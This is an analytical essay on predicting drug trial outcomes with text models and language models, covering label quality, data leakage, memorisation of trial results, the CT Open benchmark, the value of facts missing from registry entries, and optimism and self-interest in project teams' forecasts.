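Doane downloaded the registry and kept drug trials that had finished or stopped early by April 2024. After he dropped incomplete entries, 101,145 trials remained, and he used a list of disease names to identify 32,106 of them as neuroscience trials. He trained a separate model for each phase on trials that ended before 1 January 2019 and tested it on those that ended later.

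Three simple models that used word weights averaged an AUC of 0.64. BioBERT scored slightly lower, at 0.61, when trained on neuroscience trials alone, but reached 0.74 when trained on trials for all diseases and tested on the later neuroscience trials. The extra examples apparently helped more than the narrower focus did.

| Phase | AUC of the final model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.843 |
| 2 | 0.733 |
| 3 | 0.644 |
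| Average | 0.740 |

The model is weakest in phase 3, where trials cost the most. With a cut-off for classifying trials as successes or failures, it correctly identified 97% of the phase 3 successes. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, was only 0.52, so it identified about 7% of the failures, and a company using that cut-off would have gone ahead with nearly every trial.

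### Success labels inferred by an algorithm

The registry has no field for success, and earlier developers relied on sets of fewer than 20,000 hand-labelled trials. Doane instead took his labels from the Clinical Trial Outcome (CTO) dataset, which Gao and colleagues present in *Automatically Labeling Clinical Trial Outcomes* (2024). Their algorithm estimates the probability that a finished trial succeeded by combining several weak clues, including whether a later-phase trial followed, a language model's interpretation of the publications, the tone of news headlines, any p-values and the trial's status.

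Gao and colleagues checked the labels against outcomes that others had already published and got an F1 score of 91 out of 100. F1 combines the share of labelled successes that were real with the share of real successes that the algorithm found. Some labels are therefore wrong, and the effect on Doane's results depends on which ones. Random errors would make his model look worse than it is, since nobody can predict them.

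Systematic errors in the algorithm's labels could make BioBERT look more accurate than it is. For example, the algorithm might tend to label a large company's trials as successes because large companies publish more. BioBERT could learn this tendency from the sponsor field and get credit for predicting the algorithm's mistakes. Doane recommends testing the model against labels assigned by people, but he did not do this. Gao and colleagues have since made it easier, because they also labelled about 10,000 trials by hand from 2020 to 2024, nearly the same years as his test set.

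### The claim of 40% less squared error

Doane's main result is that the model had 40% less squared error than industry benchmarks. Its mean Brier score was 0.185, compared with 0.305 for forecasting the industry's success rate for every trial in a phase. Forecasting the test set's average label for every trial scored 0.192, and the model's error was about 3% lower than that.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 | Average |
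|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Brier score** | | | | |
| Doane's model | 0.163 | 0.238 | 0.155 | 0.185 |
| Industry success rate | 0.261 | 0.408 | 0.247 | 0.305 |
| Average label in the test set | 0.187 | 0.218 | 0.170 | 0.192 |
| **Log loss** | | | | |
| Doane's model | 0.637 | 0.956 | 0.634 | 0.742 |
| Average label in the test set | 0.565 | 0.629 | 0.530 | 0.575 |

Doane's own table shows that the model did worse than the second benchmark on Brier score in phase 2 and on log loss in all three phases, although he writes that it beat the benchmark on both measures in every phase.

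The industry rates scored badly because they measure the share of programs that get through a phase (29% in phase 2), while the labels measure the success of single trials by a much looser standard. The Brier score of a constant forecast $p$ is $(p-f)^2 + f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of successes. Solving for $f$ with Doane's benchmark scores implies that about 80% of his phase 1 test trials counted as successes, 77% in phase 2 and 84% in phase 3. The average labels he reports are lower (63%, 57% and 65%) because they are averages of probabilities, and he evidently rounded each one to success or failure before scoring. In phase 2, the gap between 29% and 77% accounts for 0.23 of the benchmark's Brier score of 0.408. Most of the error that the model removed came from comparing two definitions of success.

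By the same calculation, a forecaster who knew only the true share of successes in each phase would score about 0.157 in phase 1, 0.176 in phase 2 and 0.137 in phase 3, better than the model each time. This is a demanding comparison, because nobody could have known these shares exactly in advance. But it shows that the model's probabilities were poor, even though it ranked the trials fairly well.

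Doane also reports that the model came closer to the outcome than the industry rate did in 70% of trials. This figure has the same weakness, because any constant forecast above the industry rate is closer on every success and further away on every failure. Forecasting a 90% chance of success for every trial would have come closer than the industry rate in about 80% of them.

The log loss suggests that the model is overconfident. Always forecasting 50% gives a log loss of 0.693, which is better than the model's 0.956 in phase 2 and its average of 0.742. A 99% forecast for a trial that fails has a log loss of 4.6, so fairly few near-certain mistakes can make the average much worse. The training method may have encouraged these mistakes, because Doane stopped training only when the loss on the training trials themselves had not improved for three rounds, and networks trained this way often become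 overconfident. He could probably have improved the scores considerably by recalibrating the forecasts on trials held back from training.

### How the outcome gets into the text

Leakage is a separate problem that recalibration can't fix. It occurs when information about the outcome reaches a model before it makes its "forecast". Fezzi's audit, published in November 2026, measures leakage in forecasts of whether phase 3 cancer trials would run to completion or stop early. The main test set contained 675 trials that started after 2015 and had posted results, and 75.4% of them had completed.

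The worst leak came from the field for the number of patients. When a trial is registered, this field gives the planned enrolment, but after the trial ends, the sponsor replaces it with the actual number. If a trial plans for 400 patients and stops after 150, a researcher who downloads the entry later will see only 150. Fezzi recovered the original figures from the registry's archive of old versions. Ranking the trials by the ratio of actual to planned enrolment alone gave an AUC of 0.755. Planned enrolment, the only figure available to a real forecaster, gave 0.455, slightly worse than guessing.

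This leak alone can make a conventional model perform well. Fezzi trained a gradient-boosted tree model, which combines many small decision trees, on the registry's structured fields. Its AUC was 0.716 with actual enrolment and 0.556 without it.

It isn't clear whether this affects Doane's result. He lists enrolment as an input, but writes in his discussion that he removed the number of patients because it could reveal the outcome. If the field stayed in, some of the model's skill came from it, because the labelling algorithm uses the trial's status as one of its clues. "Terminated" was also among the most influential words in his phase 2 analysis, although he had removed the status field. The word may come from summaries that sponsors edited after the trial ended. However, Fezzi found that edits to fields other than enrolment barely affected forecasts, changing the AUC by at most 0.014.

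### Why later test trials may not help

The usual safeguard, which Doane used, is to train on older trials and test on newer ones. This does not remove a leak like the enrolment field, because sponsors overwrite that field in new trials too.

Inferred labels also make Doane's date split less strict than it looks. Gao and colleagues' algorithm uses evidence that appears years after a trial ends, such as a follow-up trial or a publication. It may label a trial that ended in 2018 a success because a phase 3 trial began in 2021. Someone forecasting in January 2019 could not have learned from that label.

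Related trials can also end up in both the training and test sets. Fezzi trained a model on word weights and got AUCs between 0.580 and 0.597. When she instead divided the test trials at random into groups for training and testing, the AUC rose to 0.667, because the model could then learn from other trials of the same drug.

Large language models pose an additional problem because their training data covers much of the internet, including trial results. Fezzi tested four of them by giving each a trial's design without its title, registry number or enrolment, and asking whether it recognised the trial. Claude Opus 5.5 returned the exact eight-digit registry number for 69% of the trials, GPT-5.5 for 63%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash for 46% and Gemini 3.6 Flash for 43%. Guessing such a number from a design is practically impossible, so the training data must have included these trials. When the models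 also gave a definite outcome, they were right 72% to 87% of the time.

In another test she gave the models only each trial's registry number and title. Their forecasts were almost as good as with the full design, with AUCs at most 0.016 lower. Much of their apparent assessment of trial design could therefore have been memory of the trials. However, a title also names the drug and the disease, and using general knowledge about those to make a forecast is legitimate.

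Researchers often check whether a model is relying on memorised results by grouping the test trials by the year their results appeared. If the model does just as well on the newest group, they conclude that it isn't. This check doesn't rule out memorisation for Claude, because all the trials had ended before its training data stopped, and it could still name two thirds of the newest ones. Its AUC without enrolment fell only slightly, from 0.915 for the oldest group to 0.886 for the newest.

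The remaining option is to test a model on trials that ended after its training cut-off. Fezzi found 136 cancer trials whose registry status became final on or after 1 December 2025, GPT-5.5's cut-off date, and gave the models the last version of each entry from before its status changed.

| AUC for trial completion | 675 trials, full entry | 675 trials, enrolment removed | 136 later trials, enrolment removed |
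|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.923 | 0.899 | 0.722 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.874 | 0.844 | 0.647 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.590 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.767 | 0.716 | 0.574 |
| Gradient-boosted tree | 0.716 | 0.556 | 0.566 |

Every language model did much worse. Only Claude and GPT-5.5 were clearly better than guessing. Claude's lead over the tree was large but uncertain, as the interval for the difference just includes zero.

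The later trials may also be harder to forecast, so the models' inability to recall their outcomes may not explain the whole drop. Claude's training data run to June 2026, so it could have seen the outcomes of 93 of the 136 trials, while GPT-5.5 could not. If memory were the main source of Claude's advantage, its lead should be largest on those 93 trials. Its lead was only 0.010 on them, but 0.237 on the 43 trials that ended too late for either model to have seen the outcomes. The 0.237 figure is very imprecise because only nine of the 43 trials had stopped early. Still, the results suggest that the better models have some skill at forecasting completion, though much less than their scores on older trials imply.

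### Completion is not efficacy

In Fezzi's data, a trial that runs to its planned end counts as a success even if it finds no benefit, so even a perfect forecast of completion would be little help in judging whether a drug works. Of the 434 stopped trials in her full set of 2,366, only 15.7% were recorded as stopping for lack of efficacy or futility, meaning that the trial had little chance of showing a benefit. Another 28.1% stopped because of trouble recruiting patients, 16.6% for business, funding or administrative reasons, and 8.3% for safety. The remaining entries had no stated reason or one that her keyword search could not classify.

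A model can therefore score well by spotting trials that will struggle to recruit or whose sponsors may run out of money. Such predictions are useful to someone planning a trial, but a company deciding whether to pay for phase 3 mainly wants to know whether the drug will beat the control.

Fezzi also scored the forecasts after dropping every stopped trial except those whose stated reason was efficacy or futility. This still doesn't measure success, because every completed trial counts as a good outcome, but the remaining stopped trials are closer to real drug failures. The tree, retrained on this definition, fell to an AUC of 0.425. The language models still had AUCs between 0.763 and 0.931, but they could have memorized these trials. Because 94.1% of the remaining trials were completed, a constant forecast had a Brier score of 0.057, better than any language model's score before recalibration.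 After recalibration, all four language models scored better than the constant forecast, between 0.041 and 0.055.

### CT Open

Wang and colleagues designed CT Open to test predictions of efficacy on trials whose results a model could not have seen. Developers submit forecasts before a three-month window opens, and the organisers score them only on trials whose first public results appear during the window. Developers can use any method, including web searches, because the results should not be online yet.

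Most of the work goes into checking that a trial's results were not public before the cut-off, since results often appear in a conference abstract or a company statement years before they reach the registry. The organisers start with over 10,000 trials. A language model with web search looks for any results, which cuts the pool to about 2,000. Two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, then search for results dated before the cut-off, and the organisers drop any trial for which either finds one. They also drop trials with no results after the cut-off, since there would be nothing to score. As a further check, they use a separate search engine and four databases of medical papers. GPT-5 checks whether each document returned concerns the same trial, and then whether it reports results.

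Wang and colleagues checked this screening by hand on 50 trials, spending two to four hours on each. They found no earlier results for 49 of them. For the other, they found a blurry photograph on LinkedIn of a conference poster that seemed to show partial results, and they removed that trial too. They also searched Embase, a subscription database that the screening had not used, and found no earlier results for any trial that had passed.

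The questions come in three types:

- **Superiority** questions ask whether the treatment was significantly better than the control on a given outcome measure.
- **Endpoint** questions ask whether the trial, or at least one of its treatment groups, met a given endpoint.
- **Comparative effect** questions ask whether the treatment was significantly better, significantly worse or neither.

Wang and colleagues have released two sets of past questions. Winter 2025 has 605 questions about 314 trials that had no public results before 31 January 2025. Summer 2025 has 857 questions about 240 trials, with a cut-off of 31 August 2025. The first live contest closed to entries on 31 May 2026, and the organisers planned to publish its leaderboard in the first week of September. The leaderboard had apparently not appeared by early December 2026, so the only scores are from the two past sets.

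Most of the questions have favourable answers. Trials met the endpoint in 82.5% of the winter endpoint questions and 74.7% of the summer ones, and the treatment was superior in about 60% of superiority questions in both sets. Only 43% of trials in Benjamin and colleagues' sample met their primary endpoint. That sample is not equivalent to this one, because many of the questions here concern secondary endpoints and the screening keeps only trials that eventually report usable results.

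Because of the imbalance, Wang and colleagues report balanced accuracy. Guessing scores 50% on this measure for the two types of yes-or-no question. They trained simple models on 7,292 older trials and compared them with three language models released in 2025. For each question, they also gave the language models about 15 similar completed trials with their results. One model, o3-mini, could instead search the web for up to 25 rounds, restricted to pages from before the cut-off.

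| Balanced accuracy (%) | Endpoint, winter | Endpoint, summer | Superiority, winter | Superiority, summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 71.5 | 66.5 | 63.8 | 61.6 |
| Logistic regression | 70.6 | 67.2 | 58.6 | 73.1 |
| HINT | 64.7 | 66.9 | 62.3 | 63.9 |
| o3-mini | 70.2 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 71.9 |
| o3-mini with similar trials | 73.5 | 59.0 | 69.2 | 72.9 |
| o3-mini with web search | 66.7 | 62.8 | 68.1 | 74.0 |
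| GPT-5 | 77.6 | 58.2 | 71.2 | 73.7 |
| GPT-5 with similar trials | 78.0 | 55.6 | 71.9 | 73.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.2 | 57.9 | 68.9 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with similar trials | 81.9 | 62.7 | 69.6 | 74.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that simple models remain competitive with language models. This holds for the endpoint questions in summer, where the random forest and logistic regression beat every language model. But the endpoint questions are few, and only 14 of the winter ones had a negative answer, so getting one more of those right raises the score by 3.6 points. The superiority questions, 470 in winter and 662 in summer, are a better test. On these, the language models led clearly in winter, but logistic regression caught up in summer.

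Similar past trials helped a little in most cases, though most of the gains were too small to distinguish from chance. When they hurt, the model had usually overlooked a small but important difference between the old trial and the new one. Web search cost over $1,000 for o3-mini alone, and that model's accuracy on superiority questions fell slightly in winter and rose two points in summer. One search found a patient's blog about a similar trial, which was useful. Search helped most on the summer comparative effect questions, where balanced accuracy rose from 59.8% to 92.8%. Only three of those 49 questions had an answer other than "no significant difference", so one or two correct answers account for most of that gain.

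Claude Opus 4.5's training data extended past the winter cut-off, and Wang and colleagues interpret its strong winter scores as a sign that it remembered trial results. Its accuracy on endpoint questions fell by 22 points between winter and summer. But GPT-5, which they do not flag as contaminated, fell by 19 points, so the summer questions were probably just harder. All three models are now well behind the best available, so their scores do not show how well current models would do.

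CT Open prompts the language models for probabilities, but the published results score only the chosen answers, so the models' calibration on these questions is unknown.

Wang and colleagues also examined which fields their simple models relied on, by shuffling one field at a time among the trials and measuring how much accuracy fell. Logistic regression lost the most accuracy when they shuffled the description of the endpoint or the control group. Enrolment mattered very little, as one would expect when the question is about efficacy and not completion. The standardised treatment names also had little effect. These models seem to forecast mostly from how hard the test is, for example whether the drug has to beat a placebo or an established treatment, and much less from the drug itself.

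## What the text of a trial record leaves out

A registry entry describes a trial's design but contains little about the program behind it. If experts can supply the missing information, as Doane thinks, the first two premises of the case for judgement hold: outcomes depend on facts missing from the text, and experts know those facts.

Experts have no advantage on facts nobody knows yet, such as a dangerous side effect that appears only after many people have taken the drug. The case for expert judgement therefore depends on facts that somebody knows before the result.

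### Four kinds of missing fact

The facts that somebody knows fall into four kinds:

1. public facts that appear somewhere other than the trial's registry entry
2. facts that a company has recorded but not published
3. facts that people know but have never written down
4. rare events that no past trial resembles.

Bapineuzumab, an antibody that the companies Elan and Wyeth developed against Alzheimer's disease, provides examples of nearly all of them.

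The phase 2 results for bapineuzumab, an antibody against beta amyloid, are public, but they do not appear in the registry entries for its phase 3 trials. *Targeting Beta Amyloid*, a review of these antibodies, reports that 124 patients received one of four doses and 110 received a placebo. No dose was significantly better than placebo on either primary endpoint, one for memory and thinking and one for everyday abilities. The encouraging signs came from analyses the researchers had not planned, including one of 79 patients who lacked ApoE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's. These results give experts an advantage only over a model that doesn't search the literature. Rival drugs' results are also public, and Doane points out that a competitor's success can raise the standard a new drug has to meet.

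According to a summary of *United States v. Martoma*, an insider trading case, a company press release called the drug's preliminary results "encouraging" and reported benefits in patients with certain genetic characteristics, though it admitted that the drug had not proved effective in patients generally. Elan's share price rose. The unpublished data, described in the court's opinion, looked worse. Higher doses worked no better than lower ones, as one would expect if the drug did nothing. Among patients on placebo, those without the gene variant declined much faster than those with it. An unusually fast decline on placebo makes any drug look good by comparison, so it may explain some of the benefit reported in the press release.

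Elan sent these data to Sidney Gilman, the neurologist who chaired the drug's safety monitoring committee, for him to present at a conference on 29 July 2008. He testified that on 17 July he went through the slides by telephone with Mathew Martoma, a hedge fund manager. Martoma's trades then gained about $80.3 million and avoided $194.6 million in losses, according to Mondaq's *The Second Circuit Loosens the Reins on Insider Trading Prosecutions*. These sums reflect how investors reacted to the data, not how well the data predicted phase 3. The drug later failed. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* counts four phase 3 trials with 4,570 patients, and the first two to report missed both primary endpoints.

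Interim safety data are also private, and they can be hard to interpret. Bristol Myers Squibb revised its trials of admilparant, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. *Bristol Myers trial revisions shake confidence in new class of fibrosis drugs* (Gardner, 2026) reported on 30 September that a spokesperson had then confirmed a "limited number" of liver-related safety events, including a death. It was unclear whether the drug was to blame. Less than two weeks later, the lower of the two doses met the trial's primary endpoint and the higher one did not (Gardner, 2026, *Bristol Myers dips on ‘confounding’ lung drug results*). A forecaster who learned of the liver events early and sharply lowered their forecast for the primary endpoint would have been wrong about the lower dose. The events may matter more for approval than for that endpoint.

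The placebo patients' fast decline in the bapineuzumab trial made Gilman suspect a flaw in the study or the data, although the reason for the decline was unclear. The slides contained the figures, but the suspicion was his own inference. Similarly, someone who visits trial sites may know that the raters at one hospital score the memory test carelessly, which the registry has no field to record.

*Bapineuzumab for mild to moderate Alzheimer's disease* reports two phase 3 trials in which the drug had no significant effect on either endpoint. After those trials failed, the sponsors stopped the other two phase 3 trials, which were testing the same drug in similar patients, mostly outside North America. Anyone who knew of the failures would have put the remaining trials' chance of success close to zero, though their designs had not changed. Such events are rare, but a few earlier trials had probably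 been in the same position. Other events have no precedent in the data, so a model trained on trials that ended before 2019, for instance, has no example of a trial that ran through the COVID-19 pandemic.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this kind of rare event in 1954, using an example that he and a colleague repeat in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). A sociologist's formula for predicting who will go to the cinema gives Professor X an 84% chance of going on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a leg a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast. Sticking to 84% would be absurd. The formula doesn't include broken legs because they are so rare.

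Each such fact is rare, but there are many different ones, and together they could affect a sizable share of cases. Meehl's opponents used this to argue that experts should overrule formulas whenever they saw something special about a case.

Grove and Meehl reply that experts see too many "broken legs", or exceptions that seem to justify overruling a formula. An expert and a formula are equally accurate when they make the same prediction, so any difference in accuracy comes from the cases where the expert overrules the formula. If experts were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall. But in the 136 studies Grove and Meehl reviewed, mostly about health and human behaviour, experts clearly beat the formula in only eight. They conclude that experts are usually wrong when they overrule a formula. Experts tend not to notice this because they remember the cases where they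 would have corrected the formula and forget those where they would have introduced a mistake.

The argument applies to all disagreements between expert and formula taken together. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that in some the expert has spotted something special, while in others the expert has only weighed ordinary facts differently from the formula, and less consistently. In the invented example below, bad decisions of the second kind hide the good ones of the first kind.

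| | Cases | Formula right | Expert right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert and formula agree | 80 | 56 | 56 |
| Expert has spotted a real broken leg | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Expert weighs ordinary facts differently | 16 | 11 | 5 |
| **Total** | 100 | 67 | 65 |

The expert does slightly worse than the formula. If the same expert had overruled it only in the four broken-leg cases, they would have been right 71 times and done better than the formula. Grove and Meehl thought experts might be able to learn this restraint, and recommended a high threshold for overruling a formula, but they knew of no study that had tested the idea.

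The broken leg is convincing because the fact is certain and its consequence is almost certain. Anyone can see the cast, and people in hip casts rarely go anywhere. The failure of the first two bapineuzumab trials comes close to meeting both conditions. The missed phase 2 endpoints meet only the first, because a drug can miss its endpoint in a small trial and still work. A suspicion that raters were careless meets neither.

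Drug developers can fairly object that Grove and Meehl reviewed studies of other kinds of prediction. The experts' extra information was often something like an interview, which may be worth little. A company's unpublished dose-response data could be far more informative, so an expert who uses them to overrule a text-based predictor may be right more often than the parole boards and admissions committees in those studies. But if experts with private data don't beat the model overall, their disagreements with it aren't improving the forecasts.

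### How much a missing fact is worth

The value of a missing fact can be stated exactly. Consider a group of trials whose texts are identical as far as a model can tell. Their true chances of success differ because of a fact that the text omits. Let $q$ be a trial's chance of success given both the text and the fact, and let $r$ be the forecast. The expected Brier score for that trial splits into two terms, just as the score of a constant forecast does:

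$$q(1-q) + (r-q)^2$$

Only the second term depends on the forecast. A forecaster who has only the text must give every trial in the group the same number, and the best choice is the group's average success rate, $p$. A forecaster who also knows the fact can set $r = q$ for each trial, which removes the second term. On average, knowing the fact therefore improves the score by

$$\text{gain} = E\left[(p-q)^2\right] = \text{Var}(q \mid \text{text})$$

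Information missing from the text can improve the expected Brier score of the best text-based forecast by at most the variance of the true probability among trials with identical text. Suppose 40% of the trials in such a group succeed, with half in programs that have a 60% chance and half in programs that have a 20% chance. Forecasting 40% for all of them gives an expected score of 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, where lower is better. Someone who can tell the two halves apart scores 0.24 on the better half and 0.16 on the worse half, for an average of 0.20. The improvement is 0.04, the square of each half's 0.2 distance from the average probability.

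The table shows the gain from some other facts. Each group has an average success rate of 40%, so the text alone always scores 0.24.

| What the missing fact reveals | Gain | Score with the fact |
|---|---|---|
| Half the trials have a 50% chance, half 30% | 0.010 | 0.230 |
| Half have a 60% chance, half 20% | 0.040 | 0.200 |
| One in 50 is certain to fail, the rest have a 41% chance | 0.003 | 0.237 |
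| One in five is certain to fail, the rest have a 50% chance | 0.040 | 0.200 |

The third row covers a single kind of broken leg, which is decisive when it occurs but hardly affects the average score. The last row shows what the same forecaster would gain by recognising ten such facts, each affecting a different 2% of trials. So Meehl's opponents were right that rare facts can add up, provided that experts can recognise all of them and rarely see one that isn't there.

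The variance, and therefore the gain, is smaller if the text already contains some evidence of the missing fact. For example, a large planned enrolment suggests that earlier results were encouraging.

### What curated program data add

Nobody has measured this variance directly for drug trials, but models trained on commercial databases give some idea of it. The companies that compile these databases collect facts about each drug's history that a registry entry doesn't contain. In *Machine Learning with Statistical Imputation for Predicting Drug Approvals*, Lo, Siah and Wong (2017) trained a model on more than 140 such features of several thousand drugs, each paired with the disease it was meant to treat, using data from 2003 to 2015. In MIT Sloan's *Using data science to forecast clinical trial outcomes may help biomedical stakeholders* (2019), Lo compares using a base rate to betting on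 a horse from its past wins, and using the model to also considering its pedigree, jockey and training.

Many of the database entries were incomplete. Dropping them would have distorted the results, because companies choose what to report, so Lo and his colleagues estimated the missing values statistically. Forecasts of eventual approval had an AUC of 0.78 after phase 2 and 0.81 after phase 3. The most important features were the outcomes of the drug's trials, whether the trials had finished, how quickly they recruited patients, how long they took, whether regulators had approved the drug for another disease, and the sponsor's track record. Doane says his model lacks information about the drug's performance in its earlier trials, which includes the first of these features.

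These AUCs are higher than the 0.73 of Doane's text-based model in phase 2, but they are for predicting approval, and on different trials. In his survey of earlier models, another model with curated program data reached 0.76, while HINT and LIFTED, which use the drug's molecular structure, reached only 0.65. A drug's history may therefore be more useful than its chemistry, but a proper test would add each kind of data to the same model and compare the results on the same trials.

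Siah and colleagues describe the results of a contest that Novartis held for its staff to improve on Lo and colleagues' model. From October 2019 to March 2020, more than 300 people in over 50 teams forecast whether drugs that had been through phase 2 would win approval. They could train their models on 4,903 drug-disease pairs whose outcomes were settled before 2016. The organisers tested them on 1,998 pairs settled later, of which regulators approved 186.

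| Model | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.88 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Second team | 0.84 | 0.81–0.86 |
| Lo and colleagues' method, retrained | 0.78 | 0.75–0.82 |

Only these two teams had a higher AUC than the retrained model. The winners, mostly biostatisticians, found that programs with more phase 2 patients than the average for the same disease were more likely to succeed, and this was one of the strongest predictors. Earlier approvals of the drug and a well-established mechanism of action also raised the odds, while the hardest diseases, such as cancer and Alzheimer's, lowered them. The second team found that the share of a drug's past trials with positive outcomes helped forecast success. Among drugs whose trial had met its primary endpoint, those with an earlier approval for another disease were almost twice as likely to win approval as new compounds. The second team also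 turned the trials' text into word weights, but these added little once the model had the other data.

All three models used the same databases, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.88 reflects better features and methods, and partly a quirk of the test, rather than the value of program data. Drugs fail faster than they win approval, so nearly all the settled cases among the most recent trials were failures. The approval rate was 1.8% for trials that finished after 2018, compared with 9.3% for the whole test set. Both winning teams noticed this and lowered their forecasts for those trials. The winners kept them all between 0.1% and 10%. Siah and colleagues say this helps in the contest but has little practical value.

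Some features also reflected decisions that companies had already made. A phase 2 program may be small because the company gave up after the first trial, which could explain part of the link between size and success. A company that has lost interest in a drug may never apply for an international nonproprietary name, the official generic name. Drugs without such a name were much more likely to fail, but someone deciding whether to fund phase 3 might not have that information yet.

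Even features that strongly separate good drugs from bad ones improve the Brier score only slightly when approval is rare. The second team found that cancer drugs with an earlier approval were five times as likely to succeed as those without. If half the drugs in a group had such an advantage and the group's approval rate were 11.5%, as in the Novartis data, the two halves would have a 19.2% and a 3.8% chance of approval. Knowing which half each drug was in would improve the Brier score from 0.102 to 0.096. The ranking would improve much more noticeably, which is one reason AUCs can make extra data look more useful for estimating probabilities accurately than they are.

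The databases still left out much of what Novartis's developers normally consider. Participants said this included preclinical data, detailed safety and efficacy results, and whether the drug's mechanism was biologically plausible. Companies usually keep such data private for strategic reasons, so databases built from public sources lack them. This supports the claim that company experts have relevant facts that even a good commercial model lacks, though the contest doesn't show how much those facts would have improved the forecasts.

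### Having a fact and weighing it

An expert can know the missing fact and still weigh it badly. By the Brier score, the expert does better than the text alone only if the average of $(r-q)^2$, the squared error in weighing the fact, is smaller than the variance of $q$. In the group where half the programs have a 60% chance of success and half have 20%, an expert who always knows which half a program is in, but overreacts, might forecast 80% for the good half and 0% for the bad half. Every forecast is then 20 points from the true chance, which adds 0.04 to the score and cancels the whole gain from knowing the fact. The same happens with any fact if an expert moves the forecast twice as far from the average as the fact justifies.

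An early study that Grove and Meehl describe shows how much the weighing of information can matter. In 1943 the psychologist Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with a formula that predicted new students' grades from their high school record and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both of these, plus more test scores, a personality inventory, an eight-page personal record and an interview with each student. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well. The extra information gave them no advantage, either because it was irrelevant or because they weighed it badly.

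The other study suggests that experts can be good at noticing facts and bad at combining them. In 1941 Wittman used 30 ratings to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some ratings were plain facts, such as how long the illness had lasted, but others were highly subjective, such as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. Wittman combined them with fixed weights, chosen by judgement from earlier studies. For the 343 patients, this scale was right about 81% of the time, while the psychiatric staff's predictions were right about 45% of the time. So even subjective impressions can be useful in a formula if someone records them consistently.

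The same could work for drug programs, because a model could use three of the four kinds of missing fact if someone wrote them down. A company could add published phase 2 results and its own dose-response and safety data to its model, or give the documents to a language model. It could also ask the people who visit trial sites to rate their doubts about each site from 1 to 5, and store the ratings. Being able to see these facts is therefore not enough reason to have experts produce the final probability. The winning team at Novartis divided the work similarly. Its members used their knowledge of drug development to decide which features to create and roughly how strongly some should count, and the model then applied the same rules to every drug.

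A model needs many past programs to learn how much weight to give a rating. Suppose that programs with doubtful sites succeed 20% of the time and the others 60%. A company with about 40 past programs, half of each kind, could probably detect the difference. If the rates were 35% and 45%, it would need about 750. Until it has that many, someone has to choose the weight, though they can choose it once for all programs instead of separately for each. They can't do this for an event that no past trial resembles, because there are no earlier cases from which to estimate a weight.

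## Optimism and self-interest in the estimates of project teams

The people who know most about a drug program usually work on it, and their budgets and careers may depend on whether it continues. The third premise of the case for judgement is that their estimates reflect the facts anyway. Critics often dismiss such estimates as subjective, but "subjective" can refer to at least five different faults, and fixing one may not fix the others.

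### Five faults

Suppose a drug has a 40% chance of success in its next trial, given everything that anybody knows about it.

1. Disagreement between experts. Five experts with the same evidence say 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%. Most of them are wrong, but their average is right.
2. Sincere optimism. A biologist with no stake in the drug, who has always believed in its mechanism, says 55% and would bet money at those odds.
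3. Sponsor bias. The project team says 55% because its members' work depends on the drug. They may well believe the number, but an equally well-informed outsider would say 40%.
4. Deliberate overstatement. The project leader privately thinks 40% and tells the budget committee 60%, because other teams want the same money.
5. The optimizer's curse. Every team gives an honest estimate, which is as likely to be too low as too high. The company funds the program with the highest estimate, which is probably one of those that came out too high.

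Averaging several estimates reduces independent errors but not a shared bias. If five experts make independent errors of about 10 points, their average is off by about 4.5 points, but if all five overestimate by 15 points, the average is also 15 points too high.

Sincere optimism can build up unnoticed. *Bayesian Revision vs. Information Distortion* uses drug discovery as an example of how commitment to a preferred outcome can bias the reading of new evidence. If a hypothetical team starts at 50% and then sees three results, each equally likely whether or not the drug works, its forecast should stay at 50%. If the team instead makes the small error of treating each result as 1.5 times as likely when the drug works, the odds rise from 1:1 to about 3.4:1, which is a forecast of 77%.

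Sponsor bias and deliberate overstatement both come from an interest in a high estimate, but sponsor bias is easier to correct. A team that believes its own 55% estimate will probably overestimate by a similar amount next year, whereas a leader who deliberately adds 20 points can add 30 once the committee starts to discount them.

### The optimizer's curse

James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose a company has ten programs, each with a true 50% chance of success, and the teams' estimates are unbiased with a standard deviation of 10 points. In Smith and Winkler's simulations, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), the highest of ten such estimates averages 1.54 standard deviations above the truth. The highest estimate therefore averages about 65%, although that program is no better than the other nine.

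| Programs compared, each with a true 50% chance | Average of the highest estimate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 56% |
| 3 | 59% |
| 5 | 62% |
| 10 | 65% |

An error of this size can reverse a decision. If a company had ten programs, each with a true PoS of 35%, the highest estimate among them would be about 50%. A $200 million trial of a drug that would be worth $500 million if it succeeded would be justified at 50% but not at 35%.

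The programs don't have to be equally good for this to happen. Let $V_c$ and $\mu_c$ be the estimate and the true value for the program the company chooses, and $V_b$ and $\mu_b$ those for the program that is really the best. Then

$$V_c - \mu_c \;\ge\; V_c - \mu_b \;\ge\; V_b - \mu_b$$

The left-hand inequality holds because no program's true value exceeds that of the best program, and the right-hand one holds because the company chose the program with the highest estimate. The last term averages zero because the estimate for any given program is unbiased. On average, the chosen program's estimate is therefore at least as high as its true value.

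The overshoot shrinks as the true differences between programs grow, but more slowly than researchers first thought. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reported an error in the original simulation. If three programs have true chances of 40%, 50% and 60%, and estimates err by 10 points, the highest estimate is too high by 5.4 points on average, rather than the 2.2 implied by the 2006 figures. The company still picks the best of the three 73% of the time.

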